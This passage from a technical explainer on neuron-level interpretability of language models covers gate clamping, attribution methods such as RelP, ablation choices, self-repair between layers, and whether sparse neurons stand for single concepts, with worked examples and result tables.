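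Part of this correlation could arise because a model's accuracy on grammar is low early in training and cannot fall much. But this would affect the random and perplexity-matched controls too, and their effects on grammar showed little or no correlation with the distance.

To see which tokens these neurons separate, the researchers formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens for neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B's second MLP block. They then took the ten pairs that the neuron separated most relative to the distance between their inputs. Most involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the ten pairs both pre-activations were negative. Other neurons in the block separated "and" from other tokens, or numbers from words. In every Pythia layer except the first, both pre-activations were negative in at least 30% of the most separated pairs. Pairs with two positive values were comparatively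 rare across the layers.

Those percentages should be compared with what chance would produce. If 70% of a neuron's pre-activations are negative, both values will be negative in 49% of random pairs and positive in only 9%, even if the neuron separates nothing useful. In Llama, most of the widely separated pairs had one positive and one negative value. Clamping did more harm in layers with more negative pairs, but Kong and colleagues caution that this may be partly due to how clamping works. It sets both values in a negative pair to zero, which removes their difference completely, whereas a mixed pair keeps some of its difference.

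### Is the model outside its normal range?

An intervention can harm a model's performance by removing information or by putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. Clamping sets each changed gate value to zero, which is within SiLU's normal range. The combination of these changes is less typical, because the clamped neurons in every layer can no longer take negative gate values, and the resulting errors accumulate with depth.

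The perplexity-matched control partly addresses this worry. It changes far more neurons, about 5,700 per layer in Llama, and does at least as much overall damage, but barely affects grammar, so general disruption of that size isn't enough to cause the loss on TSE. However, different abnormal states can harm different abilities, so the control doesn't prove that the highest-scoring neurons' negative values normally carry grammatical information.

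A further control would match the interventions by the length of the vector that clamping removes from each block's output. Without it, the highest-scoring neurons' negative gate values could matter more simply because those values, or the neurons' up values, are larger in magnitude.

Kong and colleagues also changed the positive gate values. Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive inputs made little difference. Setting positive values to zero was more harmful than setting negative ones to zero, and much more harmful in high-scoring neurons than in random ones. Both the positive and negative values of high-scoring neurons therefore matter, which fits the earlier finding by Sawmya and colleagues that models are unusually sensitive to changes in these neurons.

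Reversing the sign of the negative gate values in the top 2% of neurons had the largest effect, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that the sign itself matters, since the magnitudes stay the same. However, changing −0.2 to +0.2 moves the gate value twice as far as changing it to 0, so some extra damage is expected. The increase is still much more than double. Doubling perplexity adds 0.69 to the logarithmic loss that models are trained on, and this reversal added 5.86. The result shows that the sign can't be reversed safely, but a collapse of this size is also what one would expect from a model far outside its normal range.

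In a gated block, clamping also removes both the differences between negative gate values, such as −0.13 and −0.17, and the share of the up value that passes through when the gate value is slightly negative. A neuron whose gate value stayed at −0.2 could still write useful information from its up value, even though its gate wouldn't distinguish any inputs. The clamping results therefore support the claim that negative gate values matter in these neurons, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons use different negative values to tell grammatical words apart.

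### How far the result extends

Kong and colleagues selected the neurons in which they expected the largest effect, so their result can't be applied to every closed gate. Clamping 1% of neurons at random made almost no difference. But the negative values of ordinary neurons do matter collectively. In the matched control, clamping 40% of them in Llama lowered scores on the non-grammar tests by over 10 points. An analyst who ignores all closed gates could therefore miss much of what the layer does, even though ignoring a single one may lose nothing.

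ReLU-gated models learn grammar with no negative gate values, so the harm does not mean that a language model needs them to learn grammar. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports a similar result for large positive inputs. At 9 and 30 million parameters, models trained with a gate function that returns towards zero for these inputs came within about 0.1% of the loss of ordinary SwiGLU models. But removing the response to large positive inputs from already trained SwiGLU models raised their loss by 0.40 and 0.96, so they depended on a feature that similar models could learn to do without.

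Kong and colleagues published this result at the ICLR conference in 2026. It holds to differing degrees in three model families, and selecting neurons by mapping difficulty gave a similar outcome in Llama. No independent replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by October 2026. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) builds on Wasserstein neurons to decide which weights to delete from a model, which is a different question from whether the neurons' negative values matter.

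### A check before counting closed gates as off

Before using the above-zero rule, an analyst can clamp the negative pre-activations of every neuron in the planned count at zero, then measure both perplexity and performance on the behaviour under study. The matched control in Llama shows that perplexity alone is not enough. A second run should replace each negative gate value with that neuron's average negative gate value. This keeps the usual flow of the up value through a closed gate but removes the differences in how far the gate is closed.

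| Effect of using zero | Effect of using the negative average | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| small | small | the rule is adequate for this behaviour |
| large | small | closed gates pass useful up values, but the exact gate value matters little |
| large | large | differences between negative gate values probably matter |

If replacing negative values with zero does little harm but replacing them with their average does a lot, the average is probably a poor replacement, for instance because a neuron's negative values fall into separate clusters. In each case, the analyst should repeat the test on random neurons, choosing enough of them to remove a vector of similar length from the block's output.

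When the check fails, moving the cutoff may not solve the problem. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) sets the cutoff for a relevant neuron at a chosen percentile of all activations, such as the 90th, instead of at zero. This avoids counting tiny positive values but still leaves out every large negative activation. A percentile of the magnitudes would include them, and recording each gate's sign would show how many come from gates that the original rule counted as off.

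## Finding which active neurons affect the output

Kong and colleagues clamped the negative gate values of a random 1% of neurons. The model's scores barely changed, even though those neurons had been writing to the residual stream, so a neuron's activity alone doesn't show whether a behaviour depends on it.

### Four measures of rising cost

An analyst can rank neurons by:

1. the magnitude of the neuron activation
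2. the activation times the length of the output vector, which is the length of what the neuron writes
3. the activation times the gradient of a chosen output, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to that output
4. the change in the output when the analyst ablates the neuron, replacing its activation with another value

The chosen output is often a logit difference, the model's score for one next token minus its score for another. The first two measures need one run of the model. The third also needs a backward pass, which gives the gradient for every neuron at once. Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate run for each neuron, which is 458,752 runs per text in Llama 3.1 8B.

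The four measures can give four different rankings. Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates, and the chosen output m is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The first coordinate, x₁, adds directly to m. A later ReLU neuron reads the second coordinate and lowers m when it is below 3. Nothing reads the third. Leaving out normalisation,

m = x₁ − ReLU(3 − x₂).

Four neurons write to this stream:

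| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Length written | Activation × gradient | Fall in m when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | (0, 4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Each measure ranks a different neuron first. A has the largest activation but a very short output vector. B writes the longest vector, but in a direction that has no effect on m. C has the highest gradient score. D has a gradient of zero because small changes to x₂ around its value of 4 leave the later neuron off, but removing D reduces x₂ to 0 and lowers m by 3.

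Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, corrects this error by averaging the gradient as the activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. As D's activation rises from 0 to 1, the gradient is 4 until the activation reaches 0.75 and 0 after that. The average is 3, which matches the ablation result. Estimating the average with ten evenly spaced steps gives 2.8 and requires ten backward passes.

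### Why a strongly active neuron may not matter

Neuron B is irrelevant to this output, but it might matter for another output that depends on the third coordinate. An attribution score therefore applies only to the output it was computed for. For example, a neuron that raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally has no direct effect on the difference between them, even if it is important for predicting that a verb comes next.

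Neurons can also cancel each other. If one neuron adds 5 to x₁ and another subtracts 5, both get large scores and ablating either changes m by 5, but ablating both leaves m unchanged. Neurons can also be redundant. If D has a twin that also writes 4 to x₂, ablating either one leaves x₂ at 4 and m unchanged, but ablating both lowers m by 3. In both cases, single-neuron tests don't show the group's effect, so an analyst who makes a claim about a group has to ablate its neurons together.

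A neuron that is always on at nearly the same value acts as a constant. The model may depend on that constant, as Llama 2 7B depends on its massive activations, but the constant can't explain why the model outputs "are" in one sentence and "is" in another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced several tasks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand as uninformative.

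If the score uses the difference between a neuron's activations on two inputs, such as a singular and a plural sentence, a neuron with the same activation on both gets a score of zero. A neuron that is always active but whose value varies with the text can still get a nonzero score, which is a reason to prefer this method to deleting every neuron that is always active.

### How RelP treats the gate

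Arora and colleagues get their best results from an attribution method called RelP, for relevance patching, which they and Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed at the same time. For a neuron with activation v(x) on one sentence and v(x′) on its pair, the score is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

The gradient comes from a replacement model, which computes the same values as the original on the way forward but simplifies four operations on the way back:

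- It holds the scale in each normalisation step fixed.
- It holds each attention pattern fixed.
- It writes SiLU(t) as t times the logistic factor σ(t), and holds that factor fixed.
- Where a gated block multiplies the gate value by the up value, it halves the gradient.

The halving prevents double counting. The neuron from the start of the report has a gate pre-activation of 2 and an up value of 1.5, so with σ(2) fixed at 0.88, its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.64. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2.64 for the gate branch and 2.64 for the up branch, which together are twice the activation. Halving gives each branch 1.32. Without it, the attribution for a path through ten gated blocks would be about a thousand times too large (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

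Freezing the SiLU factor also changes the attribution for closed gates. SiLU is flat at its minimum, so the ordinary gradient through the gate branch is zero there, however large the up value is. RelP instead assigns the gate branch attribution in proportion to the gate value. A limitation of RelP is that it also freezes attention patterns, so it assigns no attribution to a neuron that affects the output only by changing a later head's attention pattern.

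Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and plain gradient scores against real interventions in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. They used 100 prompts for indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. RelP was more accurate than plain gradient scores, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLP blocks. This is useful evidence, but it isn't a measurement of RelP's accuracy for single neurons.

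### Subject–verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested neuron scores on subject–verb agreement in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They used four sentence templates, ranging from "The parents" to longer ones such as "The athlete that the managers like". They paired each sentence with one whose subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse, and defined m as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. For each template, they averaged each neuron's scores over 300 training pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons. They then tested this set, called a circuit, on 40 new pairs.

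The test has two parts. In the first, they kept the circuit and replaced every other neuron's activation with its mean over the dataset. In the second, they replaced the circuit's activations and kept the rest. The results give two figures:

faithfulness = (m(circuit kept) − m(all replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(all replaced))

completeness = (m(circuit replaced) − m(all replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(all replaced))

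Suppose m averages 4.0 in the full model, 0.4 with every neuron replaced, 3.7 with only the circuit kept and 0.6 with only the circuit replaced. Faithfulness is (3.7 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4), or 0.92, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4), or 0.06. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, lower completeness is better, because a low value means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

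About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both. Under integrated gradients, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the architecture singles out neurons but not the coordinates of the output. The neurons' scores were also more spread out, with more extreme values, so it took fewer neurons to reach the same total.

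The researchers also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer and sparser list. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. With RelP, which takes one backward pass instead of ten, the two were about the same size. The main results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In Llama, neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits when the researchers computed the scores without paired sentences, and also when they replaced activations with zero.

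RelP's advantage may not extend to other units. Its average error on a public benchmark that scores attention heads and whole MLP blocks is 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's, though Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method there.

### Why 200 is not the number of active neurons

The figure of 200 counts pairs of a neuron and a token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice. Even a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million such pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. The figure of 200 seems to contradict Szatkowski and colleagues, who had to keep about 48% of the neuron activations at each token, or some 220,000 across all layers, to preserve the same model's accuracy.

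Szatkowski and colleagues set the dropped activations to zero, whereas the agreement test holds the other neurons at their average values. This preserves whatever all the sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit has to supply only what differs between a singular and a plural subject. The candidates for the circuit were also all MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running and could carry the subject's number to the verb.

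The logit difference also makes the test easier to pass, because a model reduced to 200 live neurons could score "are" above "is" while scoring an unrelated word above both. The result shows that few neurons control one contrast in a fixed sentence frame, but it doesn't measure how many neurons the model needs to write the sentence.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues applied attribution to a task with several steps. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They computed RelP scores for the sum of the five highest next-token scores, without paired questions, and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that total.

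For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them, using automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron, and sorted these into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

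The researchers chose the 23 neurons from a longer list based on their meaning, so the other 234 may still be important. A negative factor reverses a neuron's contribution, which is a stronger change than removing it. In a gentler test, the researchers scaled one neuron from the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2 across all 50 questions. In most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

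Attribution scores can also show when a neuron contributes most to the output. On 10,000 addition problems, neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributed 2.4% of the output score when the sum ended in 1, and 0.04% otherwise. Its automatically generated description, based on the texts that activate it, mentions the word "and" in lists.

### Choosing a replacement value

A gradient score remains an estimate until an ablation confirms it, and the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the activation.

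| Ablation | Replacement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | removes constants that the model needs, and may be a value the neuron rarely takes |
| mean | the neuron's average over a reference set | preserves whatever the reference texts share, and may fall between two clusters of real values |
| resampled | the value from another text | adds information from that text, which may support the same answer or the opposite one |

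Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also describe replacing a neuron's activation with the constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible. This reduces the damage caused by using an unnatural value.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the units and the texts. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a random half of the hidden values in the attention blocks of Mistral 7B. The model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean values, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with values from random or generated text. Most of these attention values cluster around zero, which helps explain why zero did nearly as well as the mean. The experiment didn't cover MLP neurons. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*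 (2024), by contrast, zero ablation was disruptive enough that a circuit needed more components to keep performing well.

Setting a neuron to zero may not remove the information it carries. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts every replacement value on a scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, +1 is the neuron's normal value on the current prompt, −1 is its value on the other prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement gives −2 on the scale, which overshoots the value for a false statement. On a false statement it gives +2, twice the usual signal for "false". Zeroing this neuron therefore does not delete its information but in effect marks every statement as false.

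### How later layers compensate

Ablation can also understate a neuron's role, because later parts of the model may compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single attention heads, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. They measured a head's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the correct token's score without going through later components, and compared it with how much that score fell when they ablated the head. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has made up for the other 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect.

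Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied by token. On some tokens the model recovered very little, and on others it recovered more than the head had contributed, so ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For example, if the correct token has a score of 15, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.30. If the missing head lowers the score by 0.51, the net fall is 0.21, so the scaling hides more than half of the head's direct effect. Zero ablation can change the scale so much that the correct token's score rises.

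Ahmad and colleagues studied compensation between much smaller units, including single MLP neurons, in four instruction-tuned models that judged whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the opposite statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers, summed over a true and a false statement. The table shows the size of this reduction, and its last column shows how much one later neuron subtracted from the margin in the intact model.

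| Model | Main neurons | Margin | Fall after swap | Subtracted by one later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.8 | 53% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.5 | 54% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.8 | 55% | 5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.6 | 57% | 1.5 |

Ahmad and colleagues say that the main neurons account for more than half of the total effect. But the swap reverses these neurons' signal instead of removing it. If the margin responds roughly in proportion, moving them to the midpoint would lower the margin by only about a quarter of the total effect.

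The later neurons in the last column are counterweights. They always oppose the main neurons, and their opposition weakens when the main signal does. Suppose a counterweight contributes 0.5 − 2λ to the margin, where λ is the position of the main neuron on the scale from +1 to −1. It subtracts 1.5 in the intact model and adds 0.5 when the main neuron is at the midpoint. In a single ablation, this change would look like 2 units of repair from a backup that had switched on. Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 followed a straight line of this kind, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines predicted responses at held-out intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

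They conclude that compensation has one explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism unlikely. The evidence is good for this task, but they selected the units because their output vectors point towards or away from words for truth and falsity. The lines also hold only within the natural range of values. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below the earlier estimate of 30%. Both figures may be right, because the two studies differ in models, units and task. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports the idea that the opposition is always present. It reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token of ordinary text, with nothing ablated.

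A neuron's output vector is a poor guide to its role. Several of the neurons whose output vectors promote words for truth or falsity had no measurable effect on the verdict in the intact model, and others worked against it.

### Whether the same neurons recur

A circuit that controls one set of examples could still describe the task poorly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from one example to the next, and specific if ablating it harms performance on its own task more than on others. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

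For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of the examples. They set the circuit's units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random units from outside the circuit. The table gives results for integrated gradients first and RelP second.

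| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| share of an example's units that belong to the task circuit (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| extra accuracy lost compared with the random control, as a share of normal accuracy | 56%, 11% | 49%, 50% |
| accuracy lost on the circuit's own task minus the average loss from other tasks' circuits | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

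Large components recur across a task's examples but are not specific to the task, because nearly every task depends on the same MLP blocks. Neurons are more specific, but few recur, and over 95% of the high-scoring neurons on a typical example fall outside the task's circuit. Removing the few that do recur lowers accuracy more than removing random neurons does, by about half of the model's normal accuracy.

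Ablating the neurons specific to one task can also harm other tasks, though less severely. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and removed 55% to 72% of the accuracy on three of the multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's neurons still removed an average of 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Part of that loss comes from the two sets of science questions, whose circuits overlap.

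Indirect object identification is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the features shared across examples had no effect, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The shared features apparently represented the sentence template, and the features that identified the name varied by example. Something similar may be true of the neurons.

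The scoring method also affects which neurons are selected. Integrated gradients and RelP each found a neuron circuit for the same task, but only 16% of the neurons across the two circuits were in both. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation made less difference and didn't change the main conclusions.

These results are compatible with the finding of 200 agreement neurons. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over sentences with the same structure, so the same neuron could have the same effect at the same position each time. Li and Subramani's tasks vary more, and the top 10% amounts to 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per example, many of which probably have small and noisy scores. A small set of recurring neurons can control a narrow contrast even when most of the neurons that help with each example differ from one example to the next.

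### What a claim about a group of neurons has to show

Someone who says that certain neurons do the work should first name the work, as a measurable output on a defined set of texts. "These neurons handle grammar" is too vague to test. "These neurons determine whether the model prefers 'are' to 'is' after a plural subject" can be tested as follows:

- **Ablate the whole group together on new examples.** The harm should exceed that from random groups of the same size. Drawing the random neurons from those that are active on the same tokens and write vectors of similar length makes this a test of function instead of activity.
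- **Keep the group and ablate the other candidates.** State what was left running, such as the attention heads, because the result shows only that the group is enough with that support.
- **Use more than one replacement value.** If zero does great harm and the mean does none, the group probably supplies a constant. If only a swap with the opposite example has an effect, check that it also changes the answer in the expected direction.
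- **Look for compensation.** Compare the group's direct effect with the effect of ablating it. If the ablation has much less effect, repeat it with later components held at their original values.
- **Test other tasks.** Include a closely related task and an unrelated one. Equal harm to all of them suggests that the neurons provide something general.
- **Report how often the neurons recur.** A group found by averaging may be absent from the top scores on most individual examples.

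A group of neurons can pass some of these tests and fail others, so any claim about the group should match the tests it passes. For example, if other neurons can do the same job, keeping only the group active will preserve the behaviour, but ablating the group will do little harm. The group is then sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary.

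## Whether sparse neurons stand for single concepts

A group of neurons can be necessary for a behaviour even if no one can say what any of them responds to. Saying what a neuron stands for is a separate claim, and people often base it on sparsity. The argument runs:

1. At each token, only a few neurons are active.
2. So each neuron is active on only a few tokens, which makes it selective.
3. So the tokens that activate a neuron have one thing in common, and the neuron stands for it.

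### Where the argument can break

In a sparse layer, the same few neurons may fire at every token, and then none of them is selective. Counting how often each neuron fires is enough to rule this out.

A neuron that rarely fires may still respond to several concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to five unrelated kinds of text, including recipe quantities and the names of court cases, and each kind accounts for one token in a thousand. The neuron is then active on about 0.5% of tokens, as often as a neuron that responds to a single concept found on 0.5% of tokens.

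Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Softmax Linear Units* that sparsity can reduce interference between concepts that share a neuron. If two concepts each occur on one token in a thousand, independently, they occur together on only one in a million. The model can therefore use one neuron for both with little interference. So we would expect neurons to fire rarely whether they represent one concept or several in superposition.

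A concept can also be spread over several neurons. Four neurons with two active at a time can form six pairs. If each pair stands for one concept, every neuron takes part in three concepts and no neuron identifies any of them alone. A layer of 5,632 neurons with two active at a time is more than 99.9% sparse, yet it has about 15.9 million possible pairs. If each of those pairs stood for one concept, a single neuron would mean almost nothing on its own, despite the layer's extreme sparsity.

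None of this rules out neurons with a single meaning. It means that someone has to look at what the neurons respond to.

### SoLU, an early test

Elhage and colleagues tested whether encouraging sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret. They replaced GELU in ungated models with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of pre-activations in a layer. Softmax turns it into positive weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries. Each neuron's output therefore depends on the other neurons, and large values suppress small ones. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02).

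To measure the effect, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that looked interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, with some 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

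SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm after it, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard size, restored their performance. The interpretability figures come from models with this extra step. In a 16-layer model, LayerNorm without SoLU gave about half the gain in interpretable neurons, so the gain was not all due to SoLU.

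LayerNorm also made the result harder to interpret, because it can restore patterns that SoLU has suppressed. The table shows how SoLU and then LayerNorm change two patterns, leaving out LayerNorm's learned scale and offset.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After LayerNorm | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
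| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |

After SoLU, the pattern concentrated in one neuron is six times as long as the one spread over four. LayerNorm then gives the two the same length and returns the spread pattern to its original values. An analyst who records the values just after SoLU, as Elhage and colleagues did in the blinded test, would see the first pattern clearly and could easily dismiss the second as noise. But the rest of the model receives both patterns after LayerNorm, at equal length.

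Some evidence suggests that trained models use this route. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, although Elhage and colleagues had the same impression of others. They concluded that SoLU probably makes some concepts easier to find while hiding others in small activations.

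They later became more pessimistic about their measure too. They wrote that strong activations reveal little about whether a neuron has a single meaning in general, especially in a model designed to make its strong activations clean.

### The interpretability illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model, Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned of a related problem. As Elhage and colleagues summarise it, neurons can seem interpretable when researchers focus on the top examples and draw them from a narrow range of text.

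An invented neuron makes the mechanism clear. Suppose its activation is about 8 on recipe quantities and about 6 on the names of court cases, and close to zero on everything else. An analyst lists its top 20 examples from three samples of text:

| Text sampled | Top 20 examples | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cooking websites | all recipes | recipe quantities |
| legal opinions | all court cases | names of court cases |
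| both, mixed | all recipes | recipe quantities |

Each list is consistent, but the description it leads to is incomplete and therefore wrong. An analyst could discover this by comparing the cooking and legal samples, but not by mixing them, because the recipes activate the neuron more strongly and would fill the whole list. The analyst needs examples from several ranges of activation as well as from several kinds of text.

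Lists of top-activating passages also leave out text that fits a neuron's supposed pattern but doesn't activate it. The evaluators in the SoLU experiment saw passages that activated each neuron, but no separate examples of this kind. A neuron they labelled "music" might therefore respond only to album reviews.

### Strong activations and ordinary ones

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most detailed comparison of neurons with learned features, which they took from transcoders. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the MLP block's input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to that response. A transcoder usually has many more features than the block has neurons, but only a few dozen are active at a typical token.

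To make neurons comparable, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 32 to 128 largest-magnitude activations in each layer. They also counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units.

The coherence test is a sorting task. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 receives ten passages that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more that activates one of the two. It then classifies the last passage as A or B, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each comparison uses 500 trials.

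In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably lower when the passages came from the whole range of recorded activations. A neuron's activations were recorded only at tokens where it was among the strongest in its layer, so neither result covers the much more numerous small activations.

A high score also doesn't mean that a unit has one meaning. If unit A's ten passages are five recipes and five court cases, and unit B's are all about football, the judge can still match a new recipe to A. The task measures whether the judge can tell one unit's passages from another's.

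In a variant of the task, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 randomly chosen neurons in the same layer and clustered each neuron's stronger activations by which other units were active at the same time. The judge then had to assign a passage to one of two clusters from the same neuron, and it did this well for every clustering method they tried. So the stronger activations of a typical neuron seem to include several recognisable kinds of text, though some of these may be variations on one theme.

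### Two-word phrases

Transcoder features have a clear advantage for common pairs of words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 such phrases from web text. For each phrase, they collected passages containing it and passages containing only one of its words. They then searched the first six layers for the single unit that best distinguished the two sets.

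Finally, they checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that activated the chosen unit most strongly across a large sample of text:

| Model | Units | Phrase in the unit's top passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | features of an ordinary transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | features of a transcoder trained at several sizes at once | 21.7% |
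| Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model | neurons in the routed experts | 20.1% |

The 75.6% for Gemma 3 4B is the most favourable result for learned features. The two Qwen transcoders distinguished the passages equally well, but one matched about eight times as many phrases as the other, so the advantage of learned features depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. The test is also strict, because a neuron that responds to "social security" counts as a miss if it responds slightly more strongly to something else.

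Part of the reason may be that a layer of Gemma 3 4B has only 10,240 neurons, fewer than the 11,614 phrases that were common enough in the web text to test, while the transcoders have up to 262,144 features. The mixture-of-experts model has about 90,000 routed neurons per layer, which may be why its neurons do better than those of the dense models.

The neurons do carry information about the phrases, but it is spread across several of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski used AUC to measure how well units separated the passages. AUC is the chance that a passage with the phrase scores higher than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged 0.85 to 0.89, the best single transcoder feature 0.96 to 0.99, and eight neurons together 0.98 to 0.99. A single neuron can separate the passages fairly well even though other text activates it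 more strongly than the phrase does.

This is a reason to be cautious about another of their results. Across nine comparisons on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, factual recall and programming languages, the best single neuron outperformed the best single transcoder feature on 70 to 87 tasks and did worse on 6 to 18. But as the phrase test shows, a neuron can do well on a task by responding to something that tends to accompany the concept rather than to the concept itself.

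### One word, three neurons

A smaller case shows both ways in which the argument from sparsity can fail. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" and asked for its translation. In layer 22, three neurons were active on the word:

| Neuron | Activation | What else activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.00 | other colours and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.31 | "transparent", "display", "visible" |
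| 10102 | 1.40 | similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy" |

Each of these neurons stands for "red" and for other things as well. "Red" is what they have in common, so together they identify it more precisely than any one of them does.

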